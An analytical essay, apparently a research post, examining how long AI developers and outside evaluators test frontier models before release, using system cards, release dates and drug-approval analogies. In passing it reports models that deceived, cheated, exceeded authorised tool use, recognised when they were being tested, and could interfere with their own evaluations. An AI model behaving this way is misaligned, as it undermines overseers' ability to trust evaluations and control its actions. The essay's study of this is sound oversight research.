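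The formula gives a nearly useless range for this internal work. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 on public internet data up to May 2025, so the safety-trained snapshots it tested presumably date from that month or later. Launch came 207 days after 1 May. Without a dated internal test to set a lower limit, the formula shows only that Anthropic's own testing of those snapshots lasted between 0 and 207 days. Zero is clearly too low, given the four-day trial alone, but the card gives readers no good way to tell whether the testing took one month or six.

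When a company gives outside testers a long window, the length of its own testing is also unknown. Its staff may have tested for much longer, or they may have left much of the work to the outside testers.

### The documented windows, 2023 to 2026

The table compares the disclosed testing periods. Its last column gives the time between the first and last dates, except where a tester or company stated a length. Where a source gives only a month, the calculation uses that month's first and last days. Most of the entries for OpenAI and Google models depend on passages that miclchen quotes. METR has separately written that it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release. SecureBio gave its time with GPT-6 Astra in both business and calendar days.

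| Model and launch | Tester | What the tester or company disclosed | Length in calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began August 2022 | 0–242 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testers | "A number of weeks" of access | No usable range |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Red teamers | Access from early March | About 64–73 before launch |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 12 |
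| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took one week | 7 or more |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint | 7 |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | "15 days" or "three weeks" | 15–21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | 1 week of access | About 7 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 10 July, first results 1 August | 22–28 |
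| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access from 22 September | 0–7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Access from 4 November, first findings 14 November | 10–15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | US government testing centre | One-week window | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3–5 |
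| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | Access for 4 business days, or 6 calendar days | 6 |

Some rows give the length of access and others the length of testing, and the GPT-4 row starts with recruitment. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet row may not describe work done before release, because METR published its report on 4 April 2025, well after the February launch. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the upper limit comes from the date of METR's report, 19 November. The two weeks METR describes is well within the range.

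Both report dates come from METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, which lists METR's work since 2023. Its later entries include two reports that METR produced with the models' developers, one on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and one on Claude Opus 5.5 that September. Those reports and the models' system cards are obvious places to look for more dates.

### The windows nobody discloses

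The table includes a testing period only if somebody disclosed it, so many testers are missing. OpenAI's card for o3 names five outside groups that received the models early: METR, Apollo Research, the cybersecurity firm Pattern Labs, and the American and British government institutes. It gives a length of testing only for METR. By the end of 2025, METR had published ten reports on evaluations it carried out in partnership with developers, and miclchen found a testing length for six of them.

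Even a detailed report can omit the length of testing. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, described their joint test of the full o1 model step by step. Staff ran trial versions on practice tasks, fixed what went wrong, ran the full set, fixed more problems and ran it all again. US AISI had each model attempt 40 hacking challenges ten times. But the institutes described the timing only as "a limited period of access" before release and gave no start date, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on how long testing lasted.

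A length reported without dates can be just as hard to use. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports a one-week live bug bounty that rewarded people for finding prompt-injection attacks. An outsider would have to establish that the week ended before the launch to count it as pre-release testing.

Testing windows of zero length are the most likely to be missing, because a company has little reason to list evaluators who never got its model. METR's reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models had no company involvement, and METR does such independent work after release. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the British institute had no early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, a case that became known because journalists covered it.

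Some disclosed windows may also be shorter than the full period of testing. According to eWeek, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at multiple stages of development. The British institute's week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have followed earlier work on other versions or on the company's safeguards.

The undisclosed cases could change any average substantially. Suppose a company launches ten models and discloses testing windows of 7, 15 and 21 days for three of them, an average of just over 14 days. If the other seven had no outside testing, the true average is 4.3 days, and if they each had 28 days, it is 23.9. The table is reliable enough for statements about a particular tester and launch, but not for estimating how long the industry usually tests.

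### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

The Financial Times compared six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3. This is the best-known evidence that testing has become shorter, but the published dates show why the two figures are hard to compare.

The only documented starting point for GPT-4 is the recruitment of outside experts in August 2022. The launch in March 2023 came between 182 and 242 days later, or roughly six to eight months. The newspaper's figure of six months is at the short end of that range. The first test may have come well after recruitment began, so the formula gives a range of 0 to 242 days for GPT-4's outside testing.

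METR had 15 to 21 days with o3, so the comparison appears to be between nearly all of one model's outside testing and the smallest share of another's.

A fairer comparison would use the same measure for both models. OpenAI announced o3 117 days before releasing it. If an outsider dated o3's testing as generously as GPT-4's, it could have lasted nearly four months, or longer if it began before the announcement. For individual testers, METR would be ideal because it worked on both models and published a report on GPT-4 in March 2023, but miclchen's list doesn't say how long METR's work on GPT-4 took.

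The newspaper may still be right that testing became shorter. People who tested both models would know whether they had less time for the second, and their accounts can be credible without dates. But the published figures aren't enough to calculate how much shorter testing became.

The record is better from late 2024, because METR repeatedly tested OpenAI's models and the figures are roughly comparable. METR had 6 days with o1-preview, 7 with GPT-4.5, 15 to 21 with o3, 22 to 28 with GPT-5, and 10 to 15 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a specialised coding model. Its testing time grew for most of that period, while the press was reporting that testing time was shrinking.

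The British institute's record with Anthropic shows the opposite pattern. Before release, it had at most seven days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight with Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6 and none with Mythos 5.1. Four launches are too few to establish a trend, and Mythos 5.1 was unusual because Anthropic initially limited access to selected organisations in the United States.

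## What gaps between releases, delays and deadlines show

Release dates alone can't show whether a company has shortened its testing. People often judge testing by how soon one model follows another, because every launch has a date but few evaluators publish their testing dates. If a company used to release a model every four months and now releases one every month, they conclude that it must have cut its testing to fit, which may be true of a particular company.

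### Release intervals

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) gives dates for 67 flagship releases between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026 from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It leaves out image and video models and counts models that one company launched on the same day as one release. The table gives the average number of days between releases.

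| Period | All seven together | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 38 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | 29 | 103 | 116 |
| 2025 | 14 | 52 | 55 |
| 2026, to mid-July | 8 | 35 | 29 |

The combined figures for all seven developers are the most dramatic but the least useful for judging testing. Suppose two companies each release a model every 56 days, evenly spaced, so a new model appears every 28 days. If five more companies join at the same pace and the releases stay evenly spaced, a new model appears every 8 days, even though no company has sped up and no tester has less time. Segreto calls this a composition effect, and found that adding four more developers to the count shortened the gaps further.

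Between 2024 and the first half of 2026, the average gap between releases fell by about two-thirds at OpenAI and by three-quarters at Anthropic, the two leading companies. Google's widened in 2026. Segreto attributes some of the acceleration to companies now shipping small updates that they would once have saved for an annual flagship. Small updates can reasonably rely more on tests carried over from earlier releases, so some of the days cut from the gaps may never have been needed for testing.

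The averages are also less reliable than they look because the count may omit releases. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 survey covered a newer Meta model, Muse Spark. One omission matters when a company has made only a few releases. If the count had missed one Anthropic model in 2026, the true average gap would be about 25 days instead of 29.

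### Why the gap doesn't cap testing time

A company can test several models at once. Little's law, a result in the mathematics of queues that John Little proved in 1961, describes how this works. In any process that runs steadily, the average number of items inside it equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. Applied to safety testing, it becomes:

models in testing = release rate × testing time

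The gap between releases limits testing time only if a company tests one model at a time. A company that releases a model every 30 days and tests each for 60 days has two models in testing at any time. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, testing each model for four months would mean having about four in testing at once, which is a lot but possible for a large company.

By Little's law, an outsider who knew how many models a company had in testing could multiply that number by the average gap between releases to get the average testing time. Companies almost never disclose that number. The result is also an average, so it doesn't show how long any one model spent in testing, and it is only approximate while a company is speeding up its releases. Strictly, the calculation should also count models that enter testing but are never released.

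OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week of 21 September, and by the 28th it had cancelled a fourth, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what its internal tests had found. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes the company's pace that month as "breakneck". The cancellation came only days after the launch of Sol and Luna, so OpenAI was very probably testing GPT-6.1 Astra while it prepared the other two for release.

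Little's law doesn't account for the number of testers. When the gaps between OpenAI's releases fell from 103 days to 35, the company went from about three and a half releases a year to more than ten. Each model could still spend as many weeks in testing as before, but it would get fewer person-hours unless OpenAI tripled its testing staff or automated much of their work. Outsiders therefore can't reliably estimate the length of testing from shorter gaps, but they have good reason to ask about staffing and tools.

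### What happened to testing when Firefox sped up

Software researchers have studied the effect of faster releases using far better records than exist for AI. In March 2011 Mozilla moved its Firefox web browser from roughly one major version a year to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google Chrome.

Mozilla did this by running versions in parallel. Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, describe three channels through which each version passed before release, spending six weeks in each. About 100,000 people used the first channel, a million the second and ten million the third. A version therefore spent 18 weeks with some group of testers even though a new one came out every six weeks. Little's law gives three versions in testing at any time, which matches Mozilla's schedule. (Some of the first six weeks went on adding features as well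 as testing them.)

Khomh and colleagues compared two versions from the slow period with five from the fast one. After adjusting for how long each version was current, they found no significant difference in daily crashes or in the number of bugs people reported after release. Mozilla also fixed bugs faster. But the newer versions crashed sooner after the user opened them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was weaker quality control or a few especially disruptive bugs that had been missed by accident. With only two slow versions to compare, the result is suggestive at best.

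Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual tests from 2006 to 2012. After the switch to rapid releases, the median number of test runs per day rose from 51 to 127, while the median gap between releases of all kinds, including trial versions and minor fixes, fell from 26 days to 7. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 1,300 test runs per release before the switch and 900 after it, so testing per release fell by only about a third while the gap between releases shrank by almost three-quarters.

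Mozilla's testers also concentrated on the features most likely to break and covered fewer operating systems, though they tested each system more thoroughly. In slides of the same title, Mäntylä put the number of testers at 600 to 1,900 per release before the switch to faster releases and 7 to 34 after it. The core team stayed the same and the team of contractors nearly doubled, so most of the testers lost were volunteers. Mozilla was also spreading its testers over other projects by then, so the faster schedule may not explain the whole drop.

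A single danger missed in AI safety testing could matter more than a hundred browser crashes, but Firefox still shows that release dates can be a poor guide to testing time. An outsider who assumed that testing had shrunk in proportion to the time between releases would have greatly overestimated the reduction and missed the change in coverage.

### Launch dates that look rushed

The timing of an individual launch can be more informative than the average gap, particularly if the company changed its plans. If a company brings a launch forward after testing has begun, its testers lose time unless the original schedule had some to spare. It may well have, because a sensible schedule leaves room for fixes that the model may not need. To show that the new date cut testing short, an outsider needs the original launch date and a record of what the testers had expected to do. SecureBio supplied some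 of the second when it disclosed that it had GPT-6 Astra for a day less than agreed. But without the planned launch date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI launched the model early or handed it over late.

AI companies now release models so often that a launch within days of a rival's can easily be a coincidence rather than a reaction. Segreto's data for 2026 cover 23 releases in 197 days, and Anthropic's 29-day gap between releases implies that it made about 7 of them. That leaves 16 by its rivals, or one every 12 days. If those launches were scattered at random, any date Anthropic picked had about a 43% chance of falling within three days of one. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 16%.

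A company may react to a rival's release without shortening its own tests. Tech Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025) reports that OpenAI declared a "code red" in response to Google's launch of Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3, but the UK AI Security Institute had started testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November, so Anthropic was already well into preparing its release before Google's launch. Anthropic could still have hurried the last few days of testing, as OpenAI could have when it launched GPT-4o the day before a Google conference in May 2024. Evidence of that would be a change of plan after the rival's announcement, such as a cancelled test or a message asking an evaluator to finish early.

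A rival's launch can also lower the standard a company has to meet. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework would let it consider releasing a model that posed "critical risk" if another company had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". A company that used such an exception might test a model for as long as usual and then release it despite results that would once have stopped the launch.

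Company events are the other common reason to suspect rushed testing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* presents this timing with some suspicion. But a company that releases a model every 29 days has about a one-in-three chance of doing so in the ten days before any given event. Companies also usually know about such events months ahead and can schedule testing to finish in time. The suspicion would be much stronger if an evaluator's testing window had shrunk after the company set the event's date, or if the company had launched on time with some of its planned tests unfinished.

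### GPT-6.1 Astra and other delays

A release can be delayed for many reasons, and only some of them add any testing. Companies still like to present a delay as evidence of care, and campaigners tend to treat a fast launch as evidence of poor testing.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, is the clearest recent case of safety tests stopping a launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less likely than GPT-6 Astra to give up on hard tasks, but did not meet the company's standard for staying within the task and what it was authorised to do, or for telling users clearly what work it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that in internal evaluations the model behaved more deceptively than the earlier one and tried to use outside tools even where that could create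 a safety risk.

Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* says CNBC confirmed the cancellation on Monday 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Mother Jones dates the decision itself to the Tuesday. The Monday date means OpenAI decided within 25 days of releasing GPT-6 Astra and at least three days before the earliest possible October launch. Nobody has published when testing began, so the length of the tests is unknown. OpenAI did not announce the model because of the conference, but this is weak evidence about deadlines, since the launch was not due until later.

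OpenAI had something to gain from looking strict. That same Monday it apologised for its hacking of Australian government websites in June, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, as Mother Jones reports. But Jain named specific failures, and a top-tier model is a lot to give up for good publicity. The company's explanation is probably true, but it doesn't show that OpenAI tested the models it did release just as strictly.

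Cancellations also distort the release data. GPT-6.1 Astra will never appear in a count like Segreto's, however long OpenAI spent testing it. In the count, the longer gap before OpenAI's next top-tier model will look as if the company had slowed down.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 covered several delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, argues that AI developers need to slow down enough to handle a dangerous period safely, though he opposes stopping development. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it also paused general releases of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Business Today's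 *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes the release pause more narrowly, as covering some frontier models until Anthropic has better systems for detecting and preventing misuse.

None of these periods can simply be added to an estimate of testing time. The six weeks come before the new model exists, so nobody can test it then. Anthropic is using them to move staff to safety and security work and to protect its models from theft. The release pause gives Anthropic time to improve safeguards, which it will presumably test, but the tests may take up only a small part of the pause. The 14-day rule restricts one kind of internal use, and Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research during that time.

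Outsiders also cannot easily confirm the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share-sale filing of 26 October, so the news was at least five weeks old when it made headlines. Even this critic believes that some part of the schedule changed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

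Some delays become public only years later. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure of the model's safety properties. Outsiders couldn't have known this from the launch date, March 2023. Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. Anthropic is the only source for both delays, and outsiders can't tell from either statement how much of the time was spent on testing. Governments can also cause delays, as when OpenAI staged the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

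### How GovAI assigns causes to delays

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared each model's US release date with its EU and UK release dates, then used public sources to judge the most likely main reason for any difference.

Comparing release dates across regions holds the model constant. If Americans can already use a model, the tests needed for its first release can't explain why Europeans are still waiting. The authors found that 11% of releases reached the EU late or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. These add up to 68 cases, though a model that was late in both places seems to count twice. They tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and nine to other causes such as limited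 computing power, language support or an unfinished product. The remaining three cases are in neither group.

Companies have an interest in blaming regulators, and public sources are often just the company's own statements. The paper cautiously calls regulation the primary cause of those cases, but not necessarily the only one. It also found that whether a release is delayed can depend on the product. Claude 3 Opus reached EU users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late, while European software developers got it at the same time as American ones.

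Researchers studying safety delays could use most of this method. They could list every release, record the planned and actual dates, and name a main cause with the evidence for it, leaving the cause blank where the evidence is weak. A comparison as good as the American launch date would be harder to find. A safety delay usually holds a model back everywhere, so the actual release date can only be compared with the company's own plan, which is usually secret.

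### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Outsiders can use drug approvals to test whether deadlines harm safety decisions, even without knowing how each decision was made. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on applications within a fixed time, now ten months for most drugs. If reviewers rush to meet the deadline, the drugs they approve in the last weeks before it should turn out to have more safety problems than the others.

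Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two co-authors reported that pattern in 2008. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* summarises the corrected figures that Carpenter published after the FDA found errors in their data. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had a severe safety problem, meaning that they left the market or received the FDA's strongest warning. Of 226 other drugs, 5% did. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

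These percentages represent few drugs, roughly 13 in the deadline group and 11 in the other. In a group of 226, four or five more drugs are enough to raise the rate from 3% to 5%. Carpenter admitted missing four or five of the strongest warnings, but insisted that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. The difference between the groups remained after the correction, but the numbers were small enough that both sides argued over individual drugs.

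The more serious objection is that the drugs approved just before a deadline could be riskier even if reviewers didn't rush. Difficult applications take longer to review, and a drug that is difficult to assess may also be more dangerous.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to deal with this by comparing decisions made at the deadline with those made shortly before and after it, and with decisions that took equally long in the years before deadlines existed. If difficulty alone were responsible, slow approvals from those earlier years should show the same excess of problems. The researchers found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suggest that the damage occurs late in the review, when staff have too little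 time to discuss the drug's label and how to manage its risks.

Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the first study, responded to the second with two colleagues. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that Carpenter's team left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could affect both a drug's timing and its safety) and that its data contained clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added plausible confounders, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The agency was defending its own record, but with so few serious problems to count, its result is quite plausible. It is also compatible with a real effect too small for the data to detect.

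Later evidence tends to support Carpenter. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied deadlines that no law imposes. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and drugs approved in those surges have more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The association is strongest for the drugs that regulators rushed most. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation here because a drug's chemistry is unrelated to holiday dates, though regulators might still leave their hardest cases until the end of the year.

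### What an AI version of the study would need

An equivalent study of AI would compare models launched under time pressure with models launched without it, and count the safety problems that emerged afterwards. It would have to include models that companies delayed or cancelled, because AI companies, unlike the FDA, can usually move their own deadlines. If they postpone the models that test badly, the ones that launch on schedule will look unusually safe, and researchers could wrongly conclude that deadlines improve safety.

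For each model, researchers would need the launch date the company had planned when testing began, each later change to that date, and the start and end of testing, or at least a range. The best deadlines to study would be ones unrelated to the model, such as a conference booked a year ahead, for the same reason that national holidays are useful in the drug research.

They would then need a definition of a safety problem that applies equally to every company. It could count withdrawing a model, restricting it after launch, or urgently repairing a safeguard. Someone other than the developer should record these events over the same number of days for each model. They would need to adjust for a model's popularity, since more users find more faults, as the Firefox researchers adjusted for how long each version was in use. They would also need to account for how much more capable each model was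 than its predecessor, because a big advance could both slow testing and make the model more dangerous.

The greatest obstacle may be the small number of models. Researchers would need about 140 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Carpenter's 15% against 5%, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Segreto's seven companies made 67 flagship releases in more than three years. At their pace in early 2026, they would need about five more years to reach the total of 280. Outsiders have a disclosed testing period for only about 15 launches.

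## Reading a system card for missing, late or partial testing

Because there are so few launches to compare, outsiders usually have to judge each one separately, mainly from its system card. The card's dates, model versions and remarks about unfinished work can help them estimate how long testing lasted. These details are often many pages away from the results they affect, so readers who go straight to the results may miss them.

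### Six checks

1. Find the first day anyone outside the company could use the model and the first day the card was online. Save a copy of the card.
2. Note which checkpoint each result describes. A general rule near the front of the card often has exceptions further on.
3. Compare the contents with those of the previous model's card and list the tests that have disappeared.
4. List every outside evaluator the card names, with its subject and the dates or length of its work.
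5. Look for tests the developer chose not to run or couldn't finish. Searching for "preliminary", "constraints", "early" and "did not run" finds many of them.
6. Read the change log, if there is one, and compare the current card with the saved copy.

A missing test or date is a reason to question the developer, not proof of haste, because the explanation is often dull.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The first entry in its system card's change log is dated 6 February, so the card was online within a day of the launch.

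The second check takes longer. Anthropic states near the front of the card that results describe the final, publicly released snapshot unless otherwise noted. The exceptions include most of the slow testing and most of the outside testing.

| Work | Version tested | Time disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Most of Anthropic's own tests | Final snapshot | None |
| Automated biology tests | Several snapshots, including the final one | None |
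| Two biology trials with human participants | An earlier snapshot without safety training | Three days each |
| UK AI Security Institute, misalignment | An early snapshot | 3 working days |
| US government testing centre, biology | Not specified | One-week window |
| US government testing centre, hacking | Not specified | One-week window |
| Apollo Research, misalignment | Two checkpoints | Access from 24 and 26 January |

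Anthropic ran the biology trials on an earlier snapshot because those trials take longer. It then compared that snapshot with the released model on automated tests and judged their dangerous capabilities similar, so it applied the snapshot's trial results to the released model. For the automated biology tests, it reported the highest score from any snapshot, which is cautious because it tends to overstate the danger.

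That method works less well for behaviour, because a model's willingness to deceive people could change late in training. The British institute also tested an early snapshot, but it later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model, so it presumably did at least some checking beyond that snapshot.

Changes between the card and earlier ones have quite different causes. Anthropic dropped one test for a good reason. It covered a trick in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply, which users of Opus 4.6 can't do.

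A change to the virology trial matters more. Biology experts using Opus 4.6 had three days to write their virus protocols, one day less than those using Opus 4.5. Their protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5. This makes the newer model look slightly less dangerous, but Anthropic warns that the different time limits may explain some of the difference. Anthropic had also changed the warning level from fewer than 4.5 failures to fewer than 1.8, which makes a warning harder to trigger. The result was above both levels, so this didn't affect the conclusion.

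Anthropic also gave notice that it will probably drop some tests. Opus 4.6 did so well on most automated tests of AI research ability that the tests could no longer show it was below the danger threshold, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Five at first said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could within three months with better tools. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views, and afterwards counted none of them as saying so. Readers will have been warned if the next card omits the automated tests, but the staff judgement that replaced them is harder for outsiders to check.

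### What the outside evaluators could establish

The British institute spent its three working days testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it internally. It found no sabotage. The model refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5, and it mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Three days were evidently enough to compare models on a set of tasks. The institute cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test.

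The institute may have done other testing besides those three days. Near the end of the card, Anthropic credits the British and American government testers with assessments of weapons, hacking, safeguards and misalignment, but doesn't say who did which. It is therefore safer to say that the institute had three working days to test for misalignment than that it had three working days in total.

The American centre's two testing periods may have been in the same week or in different weeks. Anthropic reports that the centre tried hundreds of challenges in the hacking work and discovered new vulnerabilities in real software. It reports the length and purpose of the biology work but no findings.

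Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in its early tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test proves little if the model knows it is being tested. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial new experiments, which would take significant time, and declined to give a formal assessment. It asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

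Critics can fairly point out that Anthropic released the model without waiting for those experiments. In the company's defence, there is no standard test for a model that recognises tests, and developing one could take much longer than any normal launch schedule allows. Anthropic also worked on the problem itself by suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test, and found modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour. Apollo's testing was compressed rather than skipped, because Apollo did test the model and the card cites no rule requiring its formal assessment.

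### What remains unknown about Anthropic's own testing

As with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests, and the time outside testers had doesn't show how long that work took. Anthropic tested snapshots throughout training and called this its most comprehensive safety evaluation so far. That could be true even though the British institute had less time than with Opus 4.5. The two biology trials lasted three days each and could have overlapped, so they prove only that testing took at least three days. The card gives no start date, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit.

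The evidence about the pace of testing is better. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that tested it, analyse results and "fix issues under time pressure". The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to interfere with its own evaluation. It judged the risk insignificant for Opus 4.6, but warned that the problem could grow while "development timelines remain compressed". This unusually frank account shows that at least part of the testing was hurried, but testing that lasted months could also have been hurried at the end.

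The card has one clear case of time limiting a test. Anthropic did not run three of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a public benchmark, because of "infrastructural and timing constraints". The omission hardly matters, because the model solved each of the other 37 within 30 attempts. Anthropic also ran no chemical weapons tests of its own, because it prioritizes biology.

Other gaps in the hacking section are probably clerical. The text describes 15 web challenges and 22 in cryptography, but the results cover 13 and 18, six fewer in total. The results also cover five network challenges, though the text describes only four, so omitted tests can't explain every difference. Anthropic reused many descriptions from the Opus 4.5 card, so these descriptions may be out of date.

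### Change logs

The Opus 4.6 change log has entries for 6, 10 and 17 February and 6 March. They mostly correct wording and benchmark scores, and none adds a safety test that Anthropic finished late.

The log does show that one document was late. At launch, Anthropic promised a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and the log dates that report to 10 February, five days after release. According to the card, the company had already prepared its case by launch. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a version from 11 February, so METR can't have finished reviewing the final text until at least six days after release.

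Another entry revises Anthropic's description of an earlier promise. In the original card, Anthropic said it had promised sabotage reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. It changed this to "all future frontier models" in the revised card, explaining that the new wording matches the promise in the Opus 4.5 card. Anyone quoting the promise should still check the Opus 4.5 card, because the word "frontier" could exclude some models.

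Corrections to outside findings deserve the most attention. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In an unofficial copy of the card, the log entry for the next day lists findings from Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare, that were corrected to match the latest version of its report. Eleos may have been revising the report close to launch, or Anthropic may have used an old draft. The Opus 4.8 card has a smaller correction to the conditions of a test. Anthropic had reported a limit of one million tokens (the small units of text a model processes), but the budget was unlimited.

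Not every company keeps such a log in its cards. An earlier version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) survives on an Italian website, with a publication date of 16 April 2025. The later version on Google's site gives only the date of an update, 9 May, and its introduction lacks the earlier version's sentence promising a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". Someone who found only the later version would date the card more than three weeks too late and wouldn't know about the promise.

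### Late and missing cards

The table counts from the first day the public could use each model.

| Model | First public use | Card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate card | Not applicable |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | By 22 May 2026 | 0–3 days |

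Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google announced on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and that a card was "forthcoming". If Google had tested the model by then, the delay was in publishing rather than testing, but nobody outside Google could check this for another two weeks.

Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed to Google's July 2023 pledge to the White House to publish reports for all significant new public releases. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* quotes a Google spokesperson who called any suggestion of a broken promise "inaccurate". Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes an August 2025 letter in which the lawmakers accused the company of violating a second pledge, made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. In that pledge, Google committed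 to report publicly on its risk assessments and any outside testing.

Fortune reports that OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a separate card for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". This is reasonable if a stronger OpenAI model has already been through the full tests. But the public had to accept OpenAI's judgement of how capable GPT-4.1 was, which a card would have helped people check.

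xAI launched Grok 4 without a card. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish results at the time. The card that eventually appeared has 20 August as the date of its last update, so an earlier version could have been online sooner. An archived copy of xAI's website would settle that.

Gemini 3.5 Flash shows how a false report of a missing card can start. In launch week, handyai wrote in *Model Drop* that Google had published no safety card, and criticised Google for not disclosing classifications under the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's policy rather than Google's. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives the release date as 19 May 2026, and a card was online by 22 May. The card is dated only "May 2026", so Google may have published it on launch day or up to three days later. handyai could have been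 right at the time of writing, but the model now has a card.

Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is seven pages long and contains little new testing for severe risks. Google relies mainly on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had reached none of the company's danger thresholds, and judged that the new model was not materially more capable in those areas. The company ran extra hacking tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an early-warning level for that risk.

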